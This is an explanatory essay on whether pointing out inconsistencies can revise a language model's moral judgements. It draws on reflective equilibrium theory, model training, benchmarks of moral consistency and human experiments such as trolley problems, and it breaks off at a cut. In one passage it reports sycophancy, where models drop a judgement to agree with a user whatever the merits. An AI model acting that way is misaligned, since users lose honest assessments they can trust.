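# Whether inconsistency-based feedback can revise a trained model's value judgements

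## What would it mean to revise a model's values by pointing out an inconsistency?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, and people now ask such programs moral questions as well as factual ones. An answer that calls something right, wrong, better, worse or permissible is a value judgement. Value judgements are inconsistent if nobody can keep all of them without finding a relevant difference between the cases. Noticing such an inconsistency is one common reason people change their minds about moral questions. Whether a trained model can change in the same way depends partly on what counts as changing one's mind and partly on how these programs work.

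Suppose we ask a model whether a doctor may lie to a patient to spare the patient distress, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. When we ask whether a lawyer may lie to a client for the same reason, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4. The model permits the doctor's lie but leans against the lawyer's. A language model produces text by computing a probability for every possible next word and then drawing one, so if we ask about the doctor in a hundred fresh conversations, about ninety of the answers will be yes.

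Suppose somebody tells the model that these two judgements conflict, without telling it which is wrong. This is inconsistency feedback, and the model can respond in three ways. It can change its first judgement and hold that the doctor may not lie either. It can change the second and allow the lawyer's lie. Or it can keep both and name a relevant difference. Perhaps clients need the truth to decide whether to settle or go to trial, whereas a patient with an untreatable illness may have little left to decide.

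In the third way, the difference between the cases justifies the differing judgements only if the model also applies it to other cases. If the cases differ in whether someone needs to make a decision, then a doctor may not lie to a patient who is choosing between surgery and radiotherapy, and the model's broad permission for doctors to lie must be narrowed.

Unlike an ordinary correction, which supplies the right answer, inconsistency feedback only constrains the answers taken together, so the person who gives it need not know which answer is right. How far each probability should move is a separate issue, as is the possibility that two judgements agree but are both mistaken. The example is realistic enough. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tested language models on minimally varied scenarios under a single ethical stance and found that they failed to stay consistent even with their own earlier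 answers.

### Reflective equilibrium

The modern form of the idea that judgements can correct one another, with none fixed in advance, comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he asked what justifies the rules of logic and answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Goodman thought this circle was virtuous. The encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes the passage in which he describes justification as "making mutual adjustments between rules and accepted inferences".

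John Rawls carried the idea into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls starts from considered judgements, the ones a person makes when well enough informed, calm, and without a stake in the result. The person then looks for principles that would account for these judgements, and may revise either a principle or a judgement when the two conflict. Some judgements start out very firm, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but Rawls treats even these as only provisional fixed points.

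Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, points out that Rawls defined reflective equilibrium as a state of affairs, although later writers often treat it as a method. In that state, a person's judgements and principles coincide, and the person knows which principles the judgements follow from and what those principles rest on. The second condition makes the equilibrium reflective. A model whose answers about doctors and lawyers merely happen to line up would meet the first condition but not necessarily the second.

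Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium, and Norman Daniels later defined both in terms that Mikhail quotes. A narrow reflective equilibrium is an ordered pair of (a) the considered moral judgements acceptable to a given person at a given time and (b) a set of principles that economically systematises them. A wide one is a triple that adds (c) the background theories behind the winning arguments for (b), with all three adjusted to fit one another. In the running example, (a) contains the two verdicts, and (b) might contain the principle that professionals may not deceive people who rely on them. (c) would contain an account of why trust in a profession matters and whatever is known about how patients take bad news.

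Narrow equilibrium leaves a person's moral outlook more or less as it was, apart from "the smoothing out of certain irregularities", as Rawls put it. Wide equilibrium exposes the outlook to rival principles and the arguments for them, which may or may not change it radically. Rawls thought only the wide form mattered to moral philosophy. Daniels also wanted the background theories to support the principles on grounds partly independent of the original judgements, because otherwise adding the theories would give the principles no more support than the judgements already did.

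Daniels gives an example of a relevant difference in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Many people start out believing that age, like race, is morally irrelevant, and that rationing medical care by age is therefore as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everybody ages, but people don't change race. A rule that treats the old and the young differently need not leave one person worse off than another over their whole lives, while a rule that treats races differently would. Some conclude that rationing by age may be acceptable under some conditions. They have taken the third way out, and have also given up a view about age that looked secure.

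Daniels calls consistency a weak requirement. He also requires that some of the beliefs support others or best explain them. A model that gave the doctor and the lawyer the same probability would have removed the inconsistency, but it would not yet have a reason for its answer.

Feedback about two cases states no principle, so it may not count as reflective equilibrium. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, by Carl Knight, discusses a variant that would include it. The index of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* defines reflective equilibrium as the condition in which "judgments at all levels of generality are in line on due reflection". On that wording, principles and theories may still inform the reflection, but only the judgements have to agree. This version is the closest to what inconsistency feedback could bring about in a model.

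Knight also reports a disagreement that bears on the 0.4 figure. Rawls would let us discard judgements "made with hesitation", and a model that answers yes four times in ten could count as hesitant, though a spread of answers is not quite the same as felt doubt. Rawls's rule might therefore exclude the lawyer judgement at the start, which would remove the conflict before anyone had considered it. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgement likely to be rejected during reflection but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. Raz's view seems better here, since a wavering judgement may reflect a relevant consideration that the firm judgement does not.

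### A temporary state and a final one

Writers use "reflective equilibrium" in two senses, and a claim that is modest in one can be enormous in the other.

In the first sense, reflective equilibrium is a temporary state of coherence. Rawls wrote that the equilibrium "is not necessarily stable", because a new case or a closer look at the premises may upset it. For example, a person might reach equilibrium about lying, then lose it the next day after hearing about a patient who would have changed her will had she known the truth.

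The second sense is common in writing about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values people intend. There the term means the final state a person would reach after taking in every relevant fact and argument. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a theory of this type by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The theory identifies what is right with the result of extending a person's present way of deciding through more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-understanding. The page lists the reflective equilibrium of Rawls and Goodman among the theory's closest antecedents.

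In a later essay that Mikhail quotes, Rawls imagines "taking this process to the limit" and asks which conception, or plurality of conceptions, would survive rational consideration of all the feasible ones. He adds that nobody can do this. The word "plurality" matters because we can't assume a single end point without an argument. Rawls also conceded that the order in which a person meets the arguments may affect where that person settles. Getting different people to converge is harder still. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a formal model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get a whole community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

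An experiment on a language model can only test for the temporary state, because it covers a finite list of cases and the next case may always reopen the question.

### How a model gets its preferences, and why a remark does not change them

A model's judgements come from its weights, the numbers that training changes. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. The training program takes a stretch of text, hides the next word, and has the model compute a probability for every candidate. It then calculates a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the true next word a low probability. The program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step that way. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. Repeating this procedure, called gradient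 descent, over an enormous body of writing produces a model that continues text roughly as people would. Its continuations include people's moral opinions, which are not all the same among those who write about doctors and lawyers.

Developers then train the model further on narrower material. They give it sample answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same question and further gradient steps make answers like the preferred one more probable. In a variant, another model compares the answers, often using a list of written principles. A model's preferences, as far as anyone can measure them from outside, are tendencies to give some answers more probability than others, and no line of its program states a judgement such as "doctors may lie".

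The model can hold both judgements because nobody compares them during training. One rater approves a gentle answer about a doctor, another approves a strict answer about a lawyer, and both approvals adjust the same weights.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares repeated rounds of generation, critique, revision and updating to the back-and-forth adjustment by which a person reaches equilibrium. In this comparison, the model's resulting behaviour stands in for moral principles, and the developers' written guidelines stand in for background theories. Both processes are repeated, but the comparison is weaker on mutual adjustment. Training usually changes the model's answers to fit the guidelines and the raters' choices, while the guidelines change only if the developers rewrite them. A procedure that scores the answers to one question at a time also has no step at which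 the answer about the doctor could lead to a change in the answer about the lawyer.

After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Its input is the conversation so far, from which it computes the probabilities for each new word. If a user writes that the two judgements conflict, that sentence becomes part of the input and may well change the next answers, but it does not change the weights. In a new session, the sentence is no longer in the input, and the model's probabilities of answering yes are again 0.9 and 0.4.

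For a person, following an argument and being changed by it can be a single process. As Mikhail reads Rawls, the definition of wide equilibrium allows that a utilitarian could read *A Theory of Justice* and come away with a changed sense of justice. A model, however, can follow the argument in a conversation, restate it well, and apply it to the next question without being changed by it.

Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into later ones. The remark then reappears in the model's input, but the weights don't change. To change the weights, a developer has to turn the remark into training data. The developer might let the model revise its answers after the feedback, then train it to give the revised answers without the feedback. Or the developer might reward the model when its answers to related questions fit together. Consistency training changes the weights so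 that answers to related questions agree as they should.

### Direct answers and chains of thought

A model can give a direct answer to the doctor question, without writing any reasoning first, or it can write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before it answers. The weights are the same in both cases, but each word of reasoning becomes part of the input for the words that follow. The model can therefore bring up the lawyer, compare the two cases and reach a verdict that fits both.

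A revision might therefore show up when the model reasons before answering but not when it answers immediately. Training could teach a model to check its verdict against similar cases whenever it has room to write. It would then treat the doctor and the lawyer alike when it had that room, but go back to 0.9 and 0.4 when asked for one word. Such a model has learned a procedure for correcting its initial judgements, but those initial judgements have not changed. The procedure is useful, but it fails whenever the model has to answer without reasoning or does not think of the right comparison.

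The philosopher David Lewis made a similar demand of people. In a passage Knight quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that no real equilibrium exists while our official theories disagree with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". A language model's direct answer is the closest equivalent to what a person thinks outside that room. But the same weights produce both the direct answer and the reasoned one, so this similarity is not enough reason to call the first the model's true opinion and the second a performance. A full account of a revision requires measuring both.

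### Four levels of success

"The feedback worked" can mean at least four things. Suppose the model in the running example responds by deciding that the doctor may not lie after all.

1. The conflict is fixed on the spot. Later in the same conversation, the model says no about the doctor as well as about the lawyer.
2. The fix holds in a new session. Somebody who never mentions the conflict asks about the doctor and gets the new answer.
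3. The fix reaches new cases. The model also says that a financial adviser may not lie to a worried saver, although the feedback mentioned no advisers.
4. The fix shows in what the model does. A clinic has the model write to patients about their test results, and it does not slip in a false reassurance.

The first level is the easiest to reach and the easiest to misread. Models tend to agree with the user whatever the merits, which is known as sycophancy, and a sycophantic model would drop its judgement about the doctor just as readily if the complaint were groundless. The other three levels are forms of carry-over, the spread of a revision to later sessions, new cases or actions that the feedback did not mention. The second level requires either a change in the weights or a stored note of the kind described above.

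At the third level, a revision can also spread too far. A model that has learned to reject the doctor's lie should not also condemn a friend who keeps a surprise party secret, because the guest of honour is not relying on that friend for professional advice. A good test of carry-over therefore includes cases where the answer should not change.

A model can reach a later level without reaching the earlier ones. It might write scrupulously honest letters for the clinic, because its developers trained it hard on honesty in its own conduct, and still say that a human doctor may lie. It could also answer every question about lying correctly and still put a comforting falsehood in the letter. Evidence at one level is therefore weak evidence about the next. At the first three levels, the evidence can also differ between direct answers and answers that follow a chain of thought.

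## When are two value judgements inconsistent, and how often are a model's?

Before anyone can tell a model that two of its judgements conflict, a person or a program has to find the conflict. A program can easily detect some conflicts, such as a model changing its answer when two options swap places. But whether the doctor and the lawyer deserve the same verdict depends on whether the difference between them matters morally, which a program can't detect in the same way.

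The review *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) lists the lack of agreed terms and evaluation methods among the field's main difficulties. Two papers that each report an inconsistency rate may therefore have counted different things.

### Conflicts a program can find

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question in two wordings. "May a doctor lie to spare a patient distress?" and "Is it permissible for a physician to deceive a patient to prevent suffering?" mean nearly the same thing, so a model that answers yes to one and no to the other has contradicted itself. *SaGE* (2024) ran this type of test on models of its time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found all of them morally inconsistent. It also found that accuracy and consistency were not directly related, so a model could be consistently wrong. This second finding is more relevant today, since the models tested are long out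 of date.

Some disagreement between wordings is due to chance. The model in the running example judges the lawyer's lie permissible with probability 0.4, so if we ask it twice in identical words, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. To learn whether a rewording matters, an experimenter has to ask each version many times and compare how often the model judges the lie permissible.

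Reversing the options is a cleaner test because it swaps the labels A and B without changing the content. A model that picks A both times has chosen a different option each time.

In the smallest preference cycle, a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Somebody with these preferences who starts with C would pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, ending up with C again and three pennies poorer. Three choices made by tossing a coin form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that anything that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences and can therefore be exploited in this way. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show how often the cycles occur.

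### Conflicts that need a judgement about relevance

If a model asserts that professionals must never deceive people who rely on them, but also permits the doctor's lie, its stated principle conflicts with its verdict. A program could catch this conflict because of the word "never". Most principles people state have exceptions, many of them unspoken, so somebody has to decide whether the case is an exception.

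There is some evidence that models' value judgements are inconsistent. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) lab, describes what Nunes and colleagues (2024) called moral hypocrisy in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model answered consistently within a questionnaire about abstract values and within a set of concrete cases, but the values it professed in the questionnaire did not match its verdicts on the cases. *Virtue Semantics* measured in several ways how much importance Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4 gave to each virtue, to test whether the ranking predicts a model's choice when two virtues conflict. For every model, the different measures were somewhat inconsistent with one another.

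The doctor and the lawyer are an example of unlike treatment of like cases, which is the hardest kind of inconsistency to detect. No two cases are identical, so calling them alike requires a view about which differences matter. A developer could use another model to make that judgement, but the MINT review reports that several models did significantly worse than people when they had to identify the morally relevant features of a situation themselves. Standard tests tend to hide this weakness because they supply those features.

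Treating reflective equilibrium as a fixed point would give a test of consistency that needs no outside verdict on which cases are alike, but the test is only as good as the revision procedure. Let *J* be a model's set of judgements and let *R* be a procedure that shows the model all of *J* and asks it to revise whatever it thinks conflicts. The set is a fixed point if *R*(*J*) = *J*, meaning that another round of revision changes nothing. If the model answers with probabilities, the probabilities must stay the same. A model that overlooks every conflict is at a fixed point from the start, and so is a model that defends whatever it said first.

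### Arguing both sides on request

Opposite framings fall between the two groups. To detect them, a reader must be able to tell what stance a text takes but need not know which stance is right. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) is the largest test of this type. It draws on sections of Wikipedia articles with headings such as "Criticism", and a language model turned each controversy into a pair of opposing requests, giving 114,745 pairs. In one pair, the first request asks the tested model to explain why it believes that sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the second asks why it believes that they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development.

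A second language model reads both replies and scores their agreement from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). If the tested model refuses both requests, the pair scores 2, and if it refuses only one, the pair scores 0. The final score is 25 × (mean pair score + 2), which ranges from 0 to 100. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 68.8, Claude Sonnet 4 68.3, GPT-4o 24.6, and GPT-5's chat version 19.5. Newer models have since replaced all four.

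Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, and Haiku refused both requests in 15% of pairs and one of them in another 30%. Their figures imply that those refusals contribute about 30 of Haiku's 68.8 points, and that its average on the remaining 54% of pairs, where it answered both requests, is about 71. The same calculation gives 69 for Sonnet 4, which refused far less. So refusals do not explain why either model scored so much higher than GPT-4o, although Sonnet 4 also cited insufficient information for both requests in 15% of pairs. The scale is also somewhat compressed. On artificial pairs written to agree, the judging model gave 81.5 where human annotators gave 99.

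A more basic doubt is that "Explain why you believe" tells a model to argue a case, so a model that writes both essays may simply be following instructions. A low score might therefore reflect obedience more than the lack of a view. The lowest score, 7.4, went to a model that had been trained only to continue text. But framing also matters in plainer tests. Cheung and colleagues (2025), whom Gupta and colleagues cite, found that models are far more sensitive to framing than people are in moral dilemmas.

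The effect of letting the models reason first varied by model. Reasoning raised the score of one Qwen3 model from 25.2 to 49.3 and of a larger one from 42.9 to 57.4, but it barely changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.5-Air.

### Contradictions in modal logic

*Incoherent by Design?* reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, which look like the most alarming measurement. It uses four scenarios, one of them about lying to a dying mother with dementia who asks every morning where her dead husband is. Each scenario has nine questions, three in the spirit of each of three ethical theories: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by outcomes; and virtue ethics, which considers the character of the person acting. Three fairly small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) answered all 36 questions.

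AI agents and human annotators then translated each answer into modal logic, a notation with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. Finding contradictions between the translated answers takes no moral insight. For example, if one answer says an act is obligatory and another says leaving it undone is permissible, they contradict each other.

The 78% comes from the dementia scenario under deontology alone, and it amounts to seven conflicting pairs of answers out of nine. Adding up all the cells gives 9 conflicting pairs out of 36 for deontology, 7 out of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 out of 36 for virtue ethics, or 18% overall. (The paper prints averages of 22% and 14% for the last two schools, but its own cells give 19% and 8%.)

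Even 18% is probably too high. The three questions in each set should differ only in phrasing, but they also differ in meaning. In one dementia question, the objection is that the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, the objection is that telling the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", so "this" refers to lying in the first and to telling the truth in the second. Each model also answered each question only once, so some of the counted inconsistencies may be due to chance.

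The paper's worked example is not clearly a contradiction either. In one of Llama's answers, the rightness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. In the other, it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on long-term effects. The paper treats the answers as conflicting because the two descriptions are not equivalent. But a person could accept both, and both answers describe the lie as possibly compassionate.

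An example about library budgets comes closer to a real conflict. Llama called giving money to the smaller branches "morally correct" in one answer, and said in another that favouring the busy ones could be justifiable. These answers contradict each other if "morally correct" means obligatory, which is how it was translated into logic, but not if it means only permissible. Checking the logic is mechanical, but translating the answers into it still requires the judgement that the method was supposed to remove.

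### Do models have coherent values at all?

These tests all look for individual conflicts. Researchers also disagree about the larger question of whether a model's choices, taken together, reflect any stable ranking from better to worse. If they do not, inconsistency feedback would have nothing to revise.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Utility Engineering* that they do. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer directly, with only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly to estimate a probability for each preference.

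They then fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that better outcomes get higher ones. Real choices are noisy, so their version gives each outcome *x* a bell curve with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance into a probability: 0.5 at zero, close to 1 for large positive values. The fitted function predicted choices more accurately for larger models. The probability that three randomly picked outcomes form a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, against the 25% that coin tosses would give.

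Averaging over both orders removes one kind of inconsistency before the fitting begins, since a model that always answers "A" comes out as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging with an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. At $3,000 it picked whichever option came first, but at $10,000 it took the money in either order, and at $1,000 it took the car in either order. Always picking "A" seems to be how the model handles a near tie when it can't reply "neither". The averaged data also fit a utility function better across many models. The defence is convincing for near ties, but after averaging, a low cycle rate gives no information about order effects.

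Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit proves much. They took statements from the same collection and varied one property of each in seven steps, from least to most desirable. After discarding the versions in which the order of the steps was open to dispute, they had 100 of these ladders. They compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model values the property, its probability of choosing the ladder's statement over a given fixed one should never fall as the rungs go up:

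*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇.

Each model produces 3,000 such curves. On average, only 59.5% of them obeyed the rule, and the best model reached 80.1%. Yet when the same models compared two rungs of one ladder directly, they chose the higher rung 97.3% of the time. Evidently they could rank the rungs but didn't apply that ranking consistently when comparing each rung with a third option. MINT, the source of the study, gives an example in which GLM-4.5 had to choose between various levels of human happiness and saving one alligator from death. Its probability of choosing the human happiness dropped between the third and fourth rungs and again between the sixth and seventh. A large enough drop creates a cycle in which the model chooses the fourth rung over the third, the third over the alligator, and the alligator over the fourth.

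The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart in value, so even a very noisy chooser will rank a kayak, a fall in poverty and an asteroid impact without a cycle. Neighbouring rungs on a ladder are close in value, so a little noise can reverse their order. The ladder rule is also strict, because a curve fails if any of its six steps goes down, even from 0.95 to 0.90. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would require only about 92% of them to go the right way, since 0.92^6 is roughly 0.6.

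A utility function with a variance term, by contrast, treats small reversals as noise. The two measures can differ widely. Only 10.1% of the curves from the untuned base version of GLM-4.5 obeyed the rule, but on 99% of ladders the height of the rung helped predict the model's choices in held-out data. Both results make sense if a model has a rough ordering that is reliable only for large differences.

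The studies also covered different ranges of model size. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from about half a billion to 405 billion weights. Ajayi and colleagues argue against an effect of scale mainly from three sizes of GPT-5.4, of which the middle one did best. Coherence could rise steeply among weak models and level off among strong ones. Smaller models may also have learned from the outputs of larger ones, which would make any comparison by size harder to interpret.

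Reasoning made more difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family, but it helped other models much less and made GLM-4.5 worse. The last two columns of the table give the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend from the bottom rung to the top.

| Model | Curves that never fall, no reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning | Reliable trend, no reasoning | Reliable trend, with reasoning |
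|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a trend in all six models. A model that chooses the ladder's statement every time at all seven rungs produces a flat curve, which passes because it never falls. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models settling on one side, without getting better at telling the rungs apart. Settling on one side can be coherent, since one option may be better at every rung, but it is an easier way to pass than distinguishing between rungs.

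The models did worst on personal freedom and religion, where people disagree. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in their training data. That is plausible, but the religion figure comes from a single ladder and the personal freedom figure from three.

### When a model may keep both judgements

Most of these studies treat inconsistency as a defect. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues object to that assumption in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (ICML 2026). They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that for each, inconsistency is sometimes both justified and desirable. They treat consistency as a norm that a model may depart from if recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons transparent. They consider it misguided, and possibly counterproductive, for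 benchmarks to reward consistency without qualification.

A model that helps a student prepare both sides of a debate about sweatshops would score badly on *VAL-Bench*, though it has done nothing wrong. A model may also hold that lying is wrong and still excuse the lie to the dying mother, because the principle was never meant to cover a listener who cannot retain the truth.

Even some apparent cycles may not be inconsistent. Perhaps neither an alligator's life nor a modest rise in human happiness is better than the other, and making the rise slightly larger does not change that. A chooser who must answer "A" or "B" will then pick arbitrarily, and arbitrary picks for rises of similar size will sometimes look like a reversal. These choices are not contradictory, because the chooser is not judging either option to be better.

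Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome flawed training data because truths form a "relatively simple web". Queloz (2025) questions whether this is true of values. If honesty and mercy sometimes support incompatible verdicts, a set of judgements may be consistent only because it leaves out one of those values.

Consistency still has value. Itamar Pres, one of Stenseke's co-authors, also co-wrote *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, which traces sycophancy and other failures to specifying and evaluating answers one at a time. The two positions are compatible if a conflict between judgements is a reason to re-examine them but does not by itself prove an error.

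The demand for transparency is hard to apply to direct answers, however. A model that may reply only "yes" or "no" cannot give a reason, so a justified difference looks the same as a careless one. Asking for the reason afterwards helps only a little, because the model may make one up. A better check is to ask for direct answers about further cases. If the model immediately says no about the patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy, its verdicts follow the supposed difference, which is evidence for that difference even when nobody has written it down.

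The danger of inconsistency feedback is a false conflict, a claim that two judgements clash when a relevant difference separates them. False conflicts could be common even with a good detector. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 similar-looking pairs really conflict, and that the detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It then flags 90 real conflicts and 90 false ones. A model that gave up a judgement every time a pair was flagged would be wrong to do so half the time, and would lose distinctions it had been right to draw.

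How much a model should concede therefore depends on the kind of conflict. If its verdict changes when the options are swapped, the order cannot justify either verdict, and the only possible defence is that the model is indifferent between the options. If somebody claims that two cases are alike, the feedback should allow the model to answer that they are not.

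## Do people change their moral judgements when shown an inconsistency, and do they need reasoning to do it?

People often revise a moral judgement when they see it next to a similar one, and much of this revision seems to need no explicit reasoning about consistency. It is less clear whether the revisions last, because most of the experiments end within a single session. Few of them test participants on new cases.

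The experiment closest to inconsistency feedback comes from *Fallible but improvable*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. In its main study, 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, so a consistent person would rate them the same. Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw each case on a separate screen, as before, and a second group saw both cases of a pair on one screen. A third group also saw the pairs together, but first had to review their earlier ratings and say whether those were consistent.

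In the first round, 62% of the pairs received two different ratings. A person's inconsistency score is the sum of their five differences and ranges from 0 to 25. The last two columns of the table cover only the pairs that differed in the first round.

| How people judged the cases again | Score, first round | Score, second round | Average reduction | Differences removed | Differences unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
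| On separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% | 37% |
| Together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% | 25% |
| Together, after the consistency question | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% | 29% |

Showing the cases together clearly helped. The further gain from the consistency question was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and it may be smaller than it looks. The reductions calculated from the group scores are 28%, 42% and 46%. The people who answered the question also removed no more of their differences than those who only saw the cases together.

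Most of the differences were small. A total score of about 5 across five pairs means an average gap of one point per pair, or about 1.7 points among the pairs that differed at all. Some of these gaps must be noise, and a gap that arose by chance will often close by chance when people answer again. This inflates the second-to-last column, but it doesn't explain the fall in the total scores, which also count any pairs that agreed at first and differed later.

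People who openly recognised that their ratings were inconsistent reduced the inconsistency more. However, some recognised it and changed nothing, and others became more consistent without recognising it. Keeping different ratings is not always a failure, since a participant may have seen a relevant difference between the cases that the researchers missed. But this doesn't explain why some people kept ratings they themselves had called inconsistent.

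Participants were asked whether their ratings were consistent but were not told that they conflicted, so nobody received inconsistency feedback in the full sense. The questions also covered the same cases within one short online session, so the study gives evidence about whether people fix a conflict immediately, but not about whether the fix lasts or extends to new cases.

### Which judgement gives way

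Trolley problems reveal more than two equivalent cases do about which judgement people will give up, because most people answer them in a predictable way. In Switch, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to stop the train is to shove a large man into its path. Most people permit turning the train but not shoving the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

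Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, gave 336 people, most of them students at Berkeley, either one of these cases or both. On a six-point scale of permissibility, people who saw only one case rated Switch 4.42 and Push 2.39 on average. People who read both before answering rated them 4.20 and 2.63. Their gap was about a quarter smaller, and both ratings were closer to the middle of the scale.

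Lombrozo had also asked all participants whether each of six acts, including lying, torture and assassination, is never permissible, permissible if it does more good than harm, or obligatory if it does more good than harm. Only participants who leaned towards judging acts by their consequences judged the two trolley cases more alike when they saw both.

This makes sense if the cases conflict only for people who think that outcomes alone determine what is right. Somebody who believes that it is worse to use a person as a means than to kill as a side effect can point to a relevant difference between the cases and keep both judgements. But Lombrozo formed her groups by splitting the participants at the median score, and most of them had endorsed a mixture of the two kinds of answer, so the groups were not committed followers of rival theories.

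The order of the cases also mattered. People who read both rated Switch 4.59 when they read it first and 3.80 when they read Push first. Other researchers have also found that people become less willing to turn the train after condemning the push. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, argue against the usual view that this effect is irrational. On their reading, people infer that if sacrificing one person for five is wrong in Push, it is wrong in Switch too.

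That reading explains why the second judgement moves towards the first, but it doesn't justify the result. Two people with the same initial intuitions can reach different views of Switch, each consistent, because they saw the cases in a different order. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and in other people. The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The philosophers had adjusted their principles and judgements to fit each other, as in reflective equilibrium, but the experimenters had chosen their starting point.

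People also resolve the same conflict in opposite directions. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) replaced the push in the footbridge dilemma with a trapdoor, so that both acts required only a switch. Dropping the man would save five people and diverting the train would save three. When people considered each emergency on its own, 75.5% would divert the train and 41% would drop the man. When another group faced both emergencies at once, with time to use only one switch, 45% dropped the man, 18.1% diverted the train and 37.2% did nothing.

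Part of this shift requires no change of mind, because people who approve of both acts will choose dropping, which saves more lives, over diverting. But this doesn't explain the whole shift. If 75.5% approve of diverting and 41% approve of dropping, at least 34.5% approve of diverting only. These people should still divert when they face both emergencies, but only about half that many people did. At most 24.5% of people, those who refused to divert, should have done nothing, but 37.2% did, although this increase was only marginally significant (p = 0.051).

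So some people seem to have moved towards saving the most lives and others towards harming nobody. The distinction between intended harm and harm as a side effect lost support. It is the only one of the three principles that permits diverting and forbids dropping. Barak-Corren and colleagues expected this loss, because earlier research had found that few people can state that principle when asked to justify their answers. They take the result as evidence that comparison favours principles people can put into words.

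This explanation casts doubt on whether comparison improves judgement. A distinction can be sound even if the person drawing it can't explain it. If people drop every distinction they can't explain, they will become more consistent partly by losing some they were right to make. The experiment doesn't show whether that happened here, because philosophers still disagree about whether the distinction matters.

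### One counterexample and a six-hour delay

People can revise a moral principle when it conflicts with their judgement about a case. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used the Transplant dilemma, in which a surgeon could kill one person and use the organs to save five dying patients. Nearly everyone rejects this, yet most people agree that in matters of life and death we should "take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

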